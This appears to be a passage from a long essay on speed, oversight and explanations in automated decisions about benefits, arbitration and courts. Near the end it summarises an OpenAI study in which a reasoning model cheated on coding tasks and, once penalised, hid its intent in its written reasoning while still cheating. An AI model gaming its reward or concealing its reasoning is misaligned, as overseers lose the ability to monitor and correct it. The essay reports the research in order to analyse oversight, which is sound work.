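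The EU's AI Act also regulates the design of high-risk systems, including those that assess people's eligibility for public benefits or their creditworthiness. Article 14 requires providers to build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. This makes the company that built the software partly responsible for oversight. Otherwise, it could sell a tool that nobody can supervise and leave the customer's staff to take the blame.

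Article 14 does not set a review time either. It requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the risks, so a regulator could reasonably ask for the number of cases multiplied by the review minutes per case as part of the evidence. Providers were due to comply from August 2026, but the EU postponed the deadline to December 2027 for these systems and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Until then, Article 22 is the main Europe-wide rule on whether the person checking an automated decision had a real role in it.

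### Checks that have to be quick

Sometimes careful review would come too late. A bank has seconds to stop a suspicious payment before the money is gone. Companies that train AI systems face a similar problem, because a model can act faster than anyone can read its output. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. In 35 seconds, a thousand copies of a model, each writing 50 words a second, would produce 1.75 million words, which would take a person about 117 hours to read.

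The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order to stop the job. Before that, someone or something has to notice the problem and decide that it is serious enough to stop for. Carrying out the order is the quickest part of the process and may also be the least important. The Australian government could have stopped Robodebt's letters within a day, but it took about three years to decide to do so.

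People can't deliberate properly in the few seconds before a halt, so they have to do it at other times, for example by agreeing beforehand on what should trigger a halt. US stock exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day. Regulators and exchanges chose that threshold when there was no panic, so nobody has to debate whether a given fall is bad enough. The rule is public, it applies to everyone and the pause is short. Traders may disagree with the 7% figure, but they can't complain that someone singled them out.

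Reviewing a halt afterward can show whether the trigger fired at the right time, whether the halt did more harm than good, and whether anyone is owed compensation. A company that halted a training job for no good reason would lose some time and computing, but it could resume from a saved copy. If it reviewed every halt within a day or two, it could halt jobs freely, because a mistaken halt would do little harm.

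Halting can also do harm, as it did when Britain's tax authority wrongly suspended child benefit. A bank that freezes a payment may stop a fraud or leave someone unable to pay the rent. An instant check is easiest to justify if it triggers the action that people can most easily undo. That usually means holding a suspicious transfer for a few hours, or continuing to pay a benefit while an officer asks questions.

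An instant check would be more legitimate if the people subject to its rule had some say in setting it, or could at least find out what it is, and if someone other than the check's operator reviewed how it works. These measures would help even if the public never heard of them. A company that writes its own triggers, halts its own systems and reviews its own halts meets only part of this standard, however quickly it can stop them.

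### Loosening review in stages

An organization can also start with full review and reduce it as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect, review decisions for the next 400 patients afterward, and then check a weekly sample.

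This arrangement limits the time physicians spend on review. If each review took five minutes, the first 500 patients would take about 42 hours in total. After that, a weekly sample of 20 prescriptions would take less than two hours, whether the system treated 200 patients a week or 20,000. Because the workload stops growing with the number of patients, the state can keep the reviews thorough.

How much the state learns from each stage depends on how many cases it checks. A system that made mistakes 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 patients without one, so a clean record on the first 100 suggests that the error rate is probably below 3%. A clean record on all 500 would suggest a rate below about 0.6%. But if an update later raised the error rate to 2%, a weekly sample of 20 would include a mistake only about one week in three, so the increase might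 go unnoticed for the first week or two.

Those odds may be acceptable for acne creams, because a wrong choice will usually cause irritation and the patient can stop using the cream. They would be worse for a drug that could kill one patient in a thousand, because a group of 500 patients would more often than not include no deaths. The short list of treatments is as important to the pilot's safety as the schedule of reviews.

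The figures also assume that the physician notices every mistake. A physician who sees the system's choice first may just agree with it, so 100 approvals would be weak evidence that the choices were right. The physician could instead examine each of the first 100 patients' information and choose a treatment before seeing the system's choice. That would take longer, but only at the start. Review should also tighten again if the sample turns up mistakes, and if the maker replaces the system, the old system's record of 500 patients should not count in favor of the new one.

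A benefits agency could adapt this approach, but it should treat approvals and refusals differently. A wrong approval loses the agency money, while a wrong refusal can leave someone unable to pay for food. Suppose the system decides 7,200 claims a day and approves 70% of them. Officers could review all 2,160 refusals and a sample of 100 approvals before they go out. At 15 minutes each, that would take 565 hours, or about 71 officers instead of the 225 needed to review every claim. Most claimants would get their money immediately.

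Utah's laws already make a similar distinction. The state lets an AI system prescribe acne cream with less and less supervision, but from January 2027 anyone reviewing an insurer's refusal to cover treatment must use independent medical judgment. One of the 71 officers reviewing the disability claimant's file would have 15 minutes to notice that the doctor's letter was missing and write to ask for it.

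## Can deliberation be built back into an instant system?

An agency worried about its 4-second refusals can slow the system down in three ways. It can delay the release of a finished ruling, which changes only how the ruling looks. It can have the system compute for longer, by reasoning at greater length or deciding the same claim several times. Or it can add steps in which the claimant or an officer can change the result. People call all three deliberation, but they lengthen different parts of the process, and an agency that confuses them could make a claimant wait longer without improving her ruling.

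### A pause for show

The experiments on machine speed suggest that an instant answer can look shallow to people, so an agency has some reason to add a pause, mainly for rulings they think are hard for a machine.

According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the American Arbitration Association has said that nobody would trust an AI arbitrator if you "press a button, and two seconds later it gives you the answer." The association added steps that can affect the result. A benefits agency could try to get some of the same trust much more cheaply by showing a progress bar for two minutes, which would not affect the result.

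One way to judge such a pause is to ask whether it would still work if the agency disclosed it. Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795) proposed a similar test for politics, under which a policy affecting other people's rights is wrong if it cannot survive being made public. Suppose the agency wrote, "Our system decided your claim in 4 seconds. We waited two minutes before showing you the result so that it would seem more considered." Most claimants would probably trust the agency less. The pause works by misleading them about how the agency treated them. It also hides a useful fact, since someone who knows that the system took 4 seconds has a reason to check the refusal closely.

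Other delays still work when their purpose is disclosed. A 30-day hold that lets the woman send her doctor's letter works only if she knows about it. If software makes a parole official wait for its advice, the agency can explain that the wait is for forming an independent view, which is how some participants in the experiments by Park and colleagues used it. Text that appears gradually is a harder case. If it helps people read, the agency can say so, but if it works by suggesting effort, disclosure should weaken it. The experiment that Chen and colleagues proposed would show which is true.

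People might also keep responding to a pause after learning that it does nothing. In some medical trials, patients have felt better after taking placebos that their doctors told them were inert. If a disclosed pause still reassured people, the agency would not be deceiving them. But a two-minute pause on each of 7,200 claims would make claimants wait a combined 240 hours a day, and it would not correct any wrong refusals.

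### More computing

Longer reasoning can change the ruling, though not always for the better. In Posner and Saran's experiments, GPT-5, which can reason at length before it answers, followed the law more reliably than the older GPT-4o. This is weak evidence that longer reasoning helps, because the two models decided different cases and differ in many other ways. A better test would give one model the same past claims under different limits on reasoning, and compare its rulings with those of experts who had plenty of time.

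*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025), a study outside law, describes tasks on which models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. In one, models had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives, and longer reasoning led some of them to rely on misleading facts instead of sensible ones such as hours of study. Showing the models a few worked examples largely fixed this. The researchers designed the tasks to expose such failures, and models have improved a great deal since, so the study shows only that longer reasoning can do harm. Benefit files contain many facts irrelevant to eligibility, so an agency should test for this problem before paying for longer reasoning.

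The alternative is to decide each claim several times and follow the majority. How much this helps depends on whether the passes make the same mistakes. Suppose a single pass gets 5% of claims wrong, or 360 of the 7,200 it decides in a day. With five passes, the majority is wrong only when at least three of them are. If their mistakes were independent, that would happen in about 0.12% of claims, or 8 a day. But suppose every pass gets the same 4% of claims wrong for a shared reason, such as a misread rule, and only the remaining mistakes are random. The majority would then remove almost all the random mistakes but leave the 288 shared ones each day.

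A panel of models from different companies should share fewer mistakes, but perhaps not many fewer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers.

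Officers can use disagreement between passes to choose which claims to check, but unanimity is poor evidence that a ruling is right. In the example with shared mistakes, the five passes would split on about 350 claims a day. Checking those at 15 minutes each would occupy 11 officers, who would find that the majority had been right almost every time. The 288 wrong rulings would be unanimous, so they would go out without this check.

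The extra computing adds little time. Five passes run in parallel still take 4 seconds, and reasoning for ten times as long would take 40 seconds. Even then, ten copies of the system could clear 7,200 claims in an eight-hour day. An agency should use extra computing wherever tests show that it reduces errors, but more computing would not retrieve the doctor's letter from the clinic.

### The AI arbitrator, step by step

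The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator adds steps that let people change the result. It opened in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes argued only on documents. The association trained it on its own past construction awards (arbitrators' rulings) and refined it with examples labeled by experts, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025).

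Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the claimant files the case and pays $2,500. The respondent has 10 business days to agree to the process, and if it refuses, the association refunds the fee. The claimant then has 10 business days to submit arguments and evidence, the respondent has 10 to answer, and the claimant has 10 to reply. A counterclaim adds another round of 10 business days. Each party can ask for five more days in each round.

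The AI system summarizes each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and the parties check the summaries. It then writes an account of the whole case, with the key issues and a timeline, and the parties can add comments for the human arbitrator. The system also selects that arbitrator from the association's roster. If a party objects for a reason such as bias, the association removes the arbitrator and the system picks another.

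The parties do not see the remaining steps. As the American Arbitration Association describes it, the arbitrator edits the system's summaries of the key issues, reads its analysis of them and can give the system feedback. The system then drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it, and must do so within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

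Checking the summaries is valuable because it happens before the ruling. A builder who reads that he "admits late delivery" can object that he admitted delivering one batch late, at the owner's request. At a webinar reported by Mayer Brown, an association official explained the step by saying that parties often feel nobody understood them. The step also gives each party some evidence of what the system read, which may ease the doubts about thoroughness that accounted for over a quarter of the fairness gap in the bail experiment.

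However, the parties can correct only the system's account of the dispute. They never see its analysis of the issues or its draft award. If the analysis misapplies a clause in the contract and the arbitrator doesn't notice, the loser finds out from the final award. By then the arbitrator may fix only clerical, typographical and calculation errors. The association could instead send both sides the draft and allow them five business days to point out mistakes. English judges often send a draft judgment to the lawyers in confidence so that they can catch slips. Losers would be tempted to argue the whole case again, so the association would have to limit what they could raise.

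It is also unclear how much of the decision belongs to the arbitrator. The American Arbitration Association says on its website that the AI system doesn't decide cases on its own and that a human arbitrator always makes the decision. But under the rules, both parties consent to the AI system making a "preliminary decision." The association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) had the arbitrator "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" that decision, and the 2026 version added "revising as needed." The change may be only a clarification, since both versions allow the arbitrator to rewrite the whole draft.

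The time the arbitrator spends matters more. The $2,500 fee has to cover both the association's costs and the arbitrator's pay. Even if the arbitrator got all of it, at $400 an hour it would buy 6 hours and 15 minutes, enough to read about 94,000 words once. That is far more than Cigna's 1.2 seconds per refusal, but some construction files are longer than 94,000 words. An article on Mondaq raises the question of how arbitrators can check the system's output and still save time. In *AI Arbitration*, Gorer (2026) warns that automation bias could lead arbitrators to validate a result afterward instead of reasoning through the case. The association could reduce that risk by having arbitrators write down a provisional view on each issue before they see the system's analysis. This would add perhaps an hour or two of review time but would not delay the parties if the arbitrator still met the five-day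 deadline.

### What the savings are worth

The association claims that the AI Arbitrator resolves disputes 20 to 25% faster and cuts costs by 35 to 45%, and has called these figures early results. But Quinn Emanuel reports that the service had issued no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. So the figures probably began as estimates from tests.

According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the association has also claimed a larger saving of 40 to 50%, with cases taking 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. Its own timetable makes that hard to achieve. Without a counterclaim, the parties' deadlines add up to 40 business days and the arbitrator has five more, for a total of nine weeks, not including time for comments on the summaries. A case could finish in 45 days only if the parties filed well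 before their deadlines, unless the association starts counting at a later stage.

Most of this timetable is time for the parties to respond. Even if the AI system drafted an award in a few seconds, they would still have 40 business days to make their case. The association could have promised much faster rulings by cutting those rounds, as Britain's Detained Fast Track did, and it deserves credit for keeping them. Outsiders will have trouble checking the savings in finished cases because the rules keep everything about a case confidential.

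The parties in these cases also choose the process and pay for it, and either can refuse. The woman claiming a disability benefit has no other agency to go to, so a benefits agency cannot rely on consent to justify a weak step.

### Whose judgment is it?

In 2026, courts in several countries accepted AI as an aid in writing rulings but not as the source of them. In April, the Quebec Superior Court set aside an arbitrator's award in which an AI tool had invented every legal citation. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported case of a court annulling an award over AI-generated reasoning. The judgment relied on the old principle that "he who decides must hear," according to translated extracts published by Barry Sookman (2026). The parties had chosen an arbitrator to hear them, and an arbitrator who sits through a hearing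 but leaves the decision to a machine has not really heard the case. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* adds that the court held deciders who use AI to a stricter duty than lawyers who use it, because a ruling gets its legitimacy from the decider's own reasoning.

The fake citations revealed that the arbitrator had left the decision to a model. If a better model had cited real cases, the arbitrator would have delegated just as much but left no obvious trace. As models invent fewer cases, courts will lose their best evidence of delegation and will have to ask for records of how the decider worked.

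Dario Milo, a South African lawyer, recalls in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (2026) that he wrote the first draft of an award in 1999 while working as an arbitrator's assistant. The losing party found out from the bill and accused the arbitrator of delegating his decision. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal rejected the challenge because the parties had agreed to the assistance and the arbitrator had used his own judgment. Milo had based the draft on views the arbitrator already held. The American system drafts an award for an arbitrator who may have formed a view only in response to its analysis, so the order of the steps matters. Milo thinks that parties to an arbitration may agree to give AI a larger role if they know what they are agreeing to.

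Judges get their authority from the law, so the parties cannot just agree to let a machine decide their case. In *FJL v TGO* (2026), heard in the High Court of South Africa, a divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge, a lawyer serving temporarily on the bench, ordered that the children stay at the private school and that the order apply while the father appealed. Both sides agreed that the judgment contained 11 faulty references, including one to a case that does not exist.

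All three appeal judges upheld the order, but Judges Wright and Mahosi declined to discuss AI. Judge Opperman wrote separately that AI was the most plausible explanation for the invented case, though she made no finding that the acting judge had used it. She wrote that if she had been able to conclude that the true decision-maker was a machine, she would have held that this violated the father's constitutional right to have a court decide his dispute. She upheld the order after considering the evidence afresh, and said she would send her judgment to the body that regulates lawyers.

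Opperman's objection does not depend on speed either. She argued that people must be able to find and verify the law a court relies on, and a fast system could meet that demand by citing real cases accurately. It could not meet her other demand, that judicial authority remain human. But the human court was slow in this case. The law required it to treat the appeal as extremely urgent, yet it ruled 80 days after the hearing, when more than half of the school year had passed.

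India's Supreme Court went further than the South African judges. In a ruling of 2 July 2026, which Opperman quotes, it held that a decision relying on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law," whether or not they affected the outcome. It set aside the rulings of two tribunals and sent the case back. If an agency's system invented one precedent in an otherwise correct refusal, the woman would have to start again under this approach, while the South African majority would ask only whether the refusal was right. The Indian approach takes more of the parties' time but gives every judge a strong reason to check citations before signing.

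Indian courts have also written rules on AI, with different limits. Kerala's High Court issued the first in 2025, barring its district judges from using tools such as ChatGPT to draft orders or reach conclusions, according to BOOM's *AI Can Assist, Not Decide*. The Gujarat High Court's policy of April 2026 is similar but encourages using AI to make justice faster and better, according to ThePrint's *Gujarat HC bars AI use in decision-making, judgment drafting* (2026). The Punjab and Haryana High Court told district judges not to use AI even for legal research, News Arena India reports.

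In June, the Supreme Court of India's AI committee published draft national rules, the *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026*. According to The Pioneer's *Supreme Court releases draft AI rules* (2026), the draft would let courts use AI for scheduling, research, translation and summaries, but not for judgments, sentences or deciding whether a witness is credible. A judicial officer would have to make every final decision. In late November, the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) still described the rules as a draft.

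These limits depend on separating summarizing a case from deciding it, which is hard in practice. A judge who reads only a summary can miss an argument that the software left out, and her ruling will then reflect that omission. The American association's rules handle this better than an outright ban on AI decisions would, because the parties check the summaries before anyone relies on them. A court could easily adopt the same step.

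Lord Sumption, a retired UK Supreme Court justice, raises an objection that no added step could answer while a machine still decides. According to Scottish Legal News, he argues that judges need empathy, and that their impressions and moral and emotional responses are part of judging. But such responses are hard to tell from bias, as with the judges who favored the repentant defendant. Sumption also predicts that people will accept defeat less readily from a machine than from a person. The fairness gap supports this prediction, though safeguards such as a hearing can make up for the gap where the human procedure is poor. He may also be right that AI will save less time than ministers hope.

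American law gives losing parties less protection when arbitrators delegate decisions to AI. Courts can overturn an arbitration award only on narrow grounds, such as misconduct or bias. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg that he doubts an invented citation would be enough. In January 2026 the California Senate passed a bill to bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. The bill would face a challenge because federal law limits how far states can restrict arbitration.

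### What each step costs

The table applies the options to the woman's disability claim. It assumes that the system decides 7,200 claims a day and refuses 30% of them, and that an officer needs 15 minutes to check a refusal.

| What the agency adds | Interval it lengthens | Extra wait for her | Could it prevent a wrong refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A two-minute pause | Waiting time only | 2 minutes | No |
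| Five passes side by side | None | None | Yes, unless the passes share the mistake |
| Reasoning ten times as long | Processing time | 36 seconds | Sometimes, but it could also cause one |
| An officer checks every refusal | Review time | Hours with 68 officers, weeks with 34 | Yes, if the officer reads the file |
| She checks a summary of her file before any refusal | Response window | Up to 30 days | Yes, even if a document is missing |

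The wait for an officer depends on staffing. Checking a day's 2,160 refusals takes about 68 officers. With 34, the backlog would grow by 1,072 refusals a day, and after 20 working days a new refusal would wait about 20 working days to be checked. If the agency moved the 68 officers from the team that handles disputes, correction time would increase.

Checking the summary is the slowest step for the woman, but it is the only one that lets her supply the letter. The agency could list what the system has read, tell her that the file contains no medical evidence, and give her 30 days to reply. If it immediately paid the 70% of claimants whom the system approves and held only the provisional refusals, the average extra wait across all claimants would be at most 9 days. Some people would not reply. In the Robodebt pilots, only about 40% made contact, so the agency should try to phone people before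 it treats silence as agreement.

A fast system also makes it practical to go back and forth with a claimant. An officer with 32 files a day has little time to reopen one whenever a document arrives, but the system can decide the claim again in 4 seconds. If the woman sends her letter on the tenth day and it leaves out how long she can sit, the system can ask her doctor for that detail the same day, with 20 days left in the window.

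## Do explanations restore legitimacy?

An agency can explain a refusal in three ways. It can describe how its system works, for example by saying that the software compares each claim with the medical and income rules. It can give the reasons that justify the decision, connecting those rules to the facts of the case. Or it can send a text that a person or software wrote afterward to sound like reasons. Researchers and lawmakers call all three "explanations", and a claimant who is refused may be unable to tell which one she has received.

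These explanations differ in how useful they would be to the disability claimant whose doctor's letter is missing. She could learn from a description of the system that it uses information it shouldn't, such as her nationality, but not why it refused her claim. Justifying reasons would show her that the rules require medical evidence and that her file contains none. She could then send the letter or argue that the rules don't require it. The third kind could harm her. If the agency wrote that it had carefully weighed her symptoms and found her fit for light work, she might spend months arguing about her back instead of getting the letter from the clinic. Judges often write their reasons after deciding, so the timing is not a fault in itself. The text would mislead her only because it discusses her symptoms, when the system refused her claim over the missing letter.

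### Reasons about the person's own case

The best evidence that reasons affect perceived fairness comes from Germany. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people three official decisions, about an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place, and a student who applied for a master's program. Some read letters signed by a person, and others read letters stating that the decision was fully automated.

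The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. In the daycare case, one version just refused the place. A second added only that the authority had followed the "applicable regulations", and a third listed the general criteria, such as the capacity of the chosen centers. Two versions addressed the mother's own application. One told her that the centers she had chosen had no free places, and the other that she could have received an offer if she had considered centers farther away. Participants rated the fairness of the decision and of the applicant's treatment on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

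The table shows how many points each kind of reason added to a letter's rating, compared with a letter without reasons, and how much higher the human decision was still rated than the automated one. The figures control for age, gender, education and parenthood.

| Reasons in the letter | Gain for a human decision | Gain for an automated decision | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.58 |
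| "Applicable regulations" | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| General criteria | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Why this applicant lost | 0.82 | 1.21 | 0.19 |
| What would have changed the result | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.21 |

Individual reasons cut the human-AI fairness gap by about two-thirds, because they raised fairness scores more for automated decisions than for human ones. An automated refusal with individual reasons scored about 0.6 points higher than a human refusal without reasons. These gains exceed the 0.3 points added by an interpretable decision in the bail experiment, although the questions differed between the two studies.

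The nearly empty reasons are more worrying because they gave the applicant no information, yet raised the ratings of both kinds of decision. In the university case, they raised ratings of human decisions as much as individual reasons did. Henning and Langenbach suggest that the longer letters in that case may have overloaded readers. An agency could therefore improve its ratings by adding one sentence that doesn't help anyone who wants to object.

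Participants also had no way to check whether a reason was true. A letter that falsely said the centers had no free places would have earned the same rating. The experiment can therefore show that people value reasons about their own case, but not that they would notice a convincing false one. Its cases also depended on simple facts. The researchers leave open how well reasons would work where an official has to use discretion, as in deciding how much pain prevents someone from working.

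### Knowing why and being able to object

Explaining a decision may improve only some of what people care about. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) told 267 people about Kim, who applied online for a loan to buy a house or take a holiday and was refused by the bank's system a few hours later. Some participants learned how much each factor had counted and what would have led to approval. The researchers also varied whether a bank employee checked cases where the system's confidence was low, and whether Kim could contest the refusal.

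Explanations raised informational fairness, meaning how adequate people thought the information was. They accounted for about 22% of the variation in those ratings that the other factors did not explain. The chance to contest the refusal raised procedural fairness. There was no evidence that the employee's involvement affected procedural fairness, and a further analysis moderately favored no effect.

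Each extra point of procedural fairness went with a rise of 0.87 points in overall fairness, compared with 0.27 for informational fairness. Telling Kim why the bank refused therefore probably did less for the overall rating than letting Kim challenge the refusal. The chance to contest helped about as much without an explanation as with one, even though people need to know the grounds of a decision to dispute it. Participants rated Kim's situation but did not have to write an objection, so they may not have noticed how hard that would be without reasons.

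Speed had a small role in this experiment too. In the version without a right to contest, the researchers told participants that time constraints had ruled it out, so the lower rating may partly be a reaction to the bank putting speed before a hearing. Yet 47 of the 267 participants commented that leaving people out of the process could make it quick, and many of them saw this as an advantage because Kim could look for another loan sooner. Another 75 asked for more human involvement.

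### Telling people how the system works

General information about a system does much less. *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) measured legitimacy itself. In nine surveys of 384 to 538 people each, participants read short descriptions of companies using software to choose advertisements, recommend music, remove videos, hire staff or pay insurance claims. They then used a slider, with a hidden scale from -100 to 100, to rate how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate.

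Some descriptions included a safeguard. In the survey that varied only the type of decision and the safeguard, only a right to appeal scored higher than a notice alone that a computer had decided, by about 5 points. Hiring a professional to oversee the system scored about 6 points lower than the notice, and an impact assessment, in which a company studies its system's effects, scored about 7 points lower. A bad outcome for the person concerned had a much larger effect, lowering the rating by about 44 points.

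Honest information can also reduce perceived legitimacy, and sometimes it should. If an explanation exposes a bad rule, lower ratings are evidence that the explanation worked. When participants learned that a decision had depended partly on race, the average rating of decisions with good outcomes fell from 33 to -34. If an agency had told Australians that it was averaging their annual pay over the fortnights, it would probably have lost support too, but people who had worked for only half the year would have known what to object to.

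In *AI Resource Allocation*, Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) put participants closer to the position of someone who loses. They told 929 Germans that an AI system would allocate work tasks, working hours, garden plots and kindergarten places among them and 40 others. Participants stated their preferences and received what they wanted in two of the four cases. Before each result, one group saw no explanation, another saw a short list of the factors the system weighed, and a third saw a long technical account with a diagram of a neural network.

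Whether people won or lost had the strongest influence on how fair they thought the allocation was, how much they trusted the system, and whether they accepted its decision. The researchers found evidence against any overall effect of the explanations, including among people who lost. They had expected the short explanation to work best, on the theory that too much detail overwhelms readers.

This result conflicts somewhat with the German letters, where general criteria raised ratings by 0.3 to 0.5 points. Timing may explain the difference, because Henning and Langenbach put the criteria in the letter that announced the decision, whereas Esch's participants read about the system before they knew whether they had lost. Neither version in Esch's experiment explained why a particular person did not get the garden plot, so the study is evidence against using a description of the system as a remedy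 but provides little evidence about individual reasons.

### A judge who sounds fair

If the result matters so much, even good reasons may fail to persuade people who lose. Robinson and Evans (2025) tested this in *Does Procedural Fairness Impact Public Perception of Judicial Opinions?*, using court rulings on two subjects that divide Americans. In 2017, 861 people watched a video of a police chase that ended when an officer ran the driver off the road. In 2018, 1,785 people watched footage of an anti-abortion protest outside a clinic. Each participant then read part of a ruling for one side or the other.

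In the even-handed half of the rulings, the court called the case difficult, said the losing side had made a good point, and mentioned that it had engaged in "much deliberation". In the other half, it called the answer obvious and dismissed the losing side. Even-handed reasoning raised ratings of the decision's fairness by 5% in the first experiment and 3% in the second. Agreement with the result raised them by 20% and 33%. Agreement also raised support for the courts as institutions, the researchers' measure of legitimacy, but the style of reasoning had no detectable effect on that support.

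In the first experiment, participants wrongly answered about a third of the questions checking whether they had noticed the style of reasoning, and the second gave similar results. The style had a larger effect on fairness among those who had noticed it, but still not on legitimacy. The researchers add that reasons might matter more in an individual case such as a benefits claim, which does not touch on anyone's political identity. However, the claimant has a financial stake in the decision, so she is unlikely to read the reasons neutrally either.

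A court or a fast system can add the words "much deliberation" to a ruling whether or not it deliberated. The experiment suggests that an agency would gain little by doing so, which somewhat reduces the temptation.

### Explanations for the person deciding

Explanations can also go to officials, who might use them to resist bad advice from a machine. People subject to the decision would then benefit without reading the explanations themselves. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) asked 48 Americans without legal expertise to decide whether to grant parole. They decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the AI was against Black or white candidates. Both the advice and the charts were artificially generated.

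Participants were right about 60% of the time in all three conditions. The gap between their accuracy on Black and white candidates averaged 27 percentage points when they worked alone, 17 with the recommendation, and 11 with both the recommendation and the chart. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer.

But each participant judged 8 candidates alone, 16 with the recommendation and 32 with the chart, and chance produces larger gaps between smaller groups. Someone who judged both races equally well and was right 60% of the time would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points in the three conditions. The researchers concluded from a simulation beforehand that the unequal numbers would not distort their results, but chance alone could produce most of the pattern they found. Participants followed the AI 57% of the time with the charts and 59% without them, which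 was not a significant difference, and they found the charts harder to use. The study is weak evidence that explaining a system to officials protects the people they judge.

### What European law requires

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organization makes automated decisions about them. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. An Austrian court found in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet's explanation was inadequate, but the customer was still trying to enforce that ruling years later.

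The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not follow them. It might be enough to show how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company objects that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

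A company that must describe what it actually did is not allowed, at least in principle, to invent a convincing explanation instead. But the customer would struggle to prove that a plausible explanation was false, so the regulator's power to see the protected information matters as much as the customer's right to a summary.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act goes further in one respect, because it covers decisions that an organization bases on the output of certain high-risk systems even if a person makes the final decision. People affected by such a decision can ask the organization for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Explaining the system's role concerns the procedure, while explaining the main elements of the decision comes closer to giving reasons that justify it. Henning and Langenbach, who discuss the article under its draft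 number, 68c, point out that it does not settle what form the explanation should take. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and the postponement of the Act's high-risk rules to December 2027 may limit its use until then.

Both rights let people ask for an explanation after the decision, so neither creates a response window before it. The GDPR normally gives an organization a month to reply, plus two more for complex requests. If the disability claimant had 30 days to object, she might receive the explanation on the last day or long afterward. A system that rules in 4 seconds could attach its reasons to the refusal, so the agency would have little excuse for making her ask for them.

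Section 39 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act lets authorities omit reasons from automated decisions when the circumstances do not call for them. But the experiment with the German letters suggests that reasons improve ratings most for the decisions this exception covers.

### Reasons in seconds

The hardest objection to relying on explanations is that a language model can write good ones for almost any result. It writes a refusal letter by generating text that fits the file, the rules and the refusal, which doesn't guarantee that the letter describes what led to the refusal. If an agency gave a model the same claim twice, asking it to justify an approval and then a refusal, it might get two persuasive letters. In that case, the quality of either letter would not be evidence that the result was right.

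Detailed reasons used to be some evidence of care because they took time to write. An officer who wrote two pages on a back injury claim had at least spent an hour thinking about it. A model can produce two pages in seconds, so a claimant can no longer infer from their length that anyone considered her case. People who judge quality by apparent effort may keep making that inference for some time.

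Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but training can make that record less reliable. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks, earning a high score without solving the problem as intended. The model often stated its plan to cheat in its written reasoning. When the researchers penalized such statements heavily, it learned to hide its intent but went on cheating. They recommend against putting strong pressure of this kind on a model's written reasoning.

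A benefits agency could unintentionally create the same problem if it trained its system to write letters that led to fewer complaints. Complaints could fall because the system decided more carefully, but also because its letters left out whatever claimants tend to dispute, and the agency would see a drop either way. The OpenAI experiment concerns a model's working notes during training, so it does not show how often refusal letters mislead people. It does show that pressure on the wording can make the stated reasons a poor guide to the conduct they are supposed to reveal.

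### Judges who justify and judges who sign

Defenders of AI-written reasons can reply that judges' opinions also justify a decision more than they describe how it was reached. A judge may reach a conclusion by instinct and then look for the law that supports it. In the war crimes experiment, none of the judges mentioned sympathy for the repentant defendant, though it seems to have affected their decisions. Lawyers usually ask whether the law and facts stated in an opinion support the result, and a higher court can answer that without knowing what the judge was thinking.

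This reply is right about one use of reasons. If the agency writes that the rules require medical evidence and that the file has none, the claimant can check both statements, whether a person or a machine wrote them. But such checks can miss what influenced the decision. A higher court reading the opinions in the war crimes experiment would have found no trace of the sympathy, and a reader of a machine's letters would be just as unlikely to notice that the system treated people differently according to their names.

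The reply also leaves out the judge's role in writing and defending the reasons for a decision. Northon Salomão De Oliveira, a Brazilian lawyer, argues in an abstract published on Legal Theory Blog (*De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power*, 2026) that giving reasons is part of what makes a court's power binding. On this view, the parties must be able to get a case-specific justification that a human judge has written and can defend. De Oliveira adds that even statistical systems with high overall accuracy cannot supply one, because they produce correlations.

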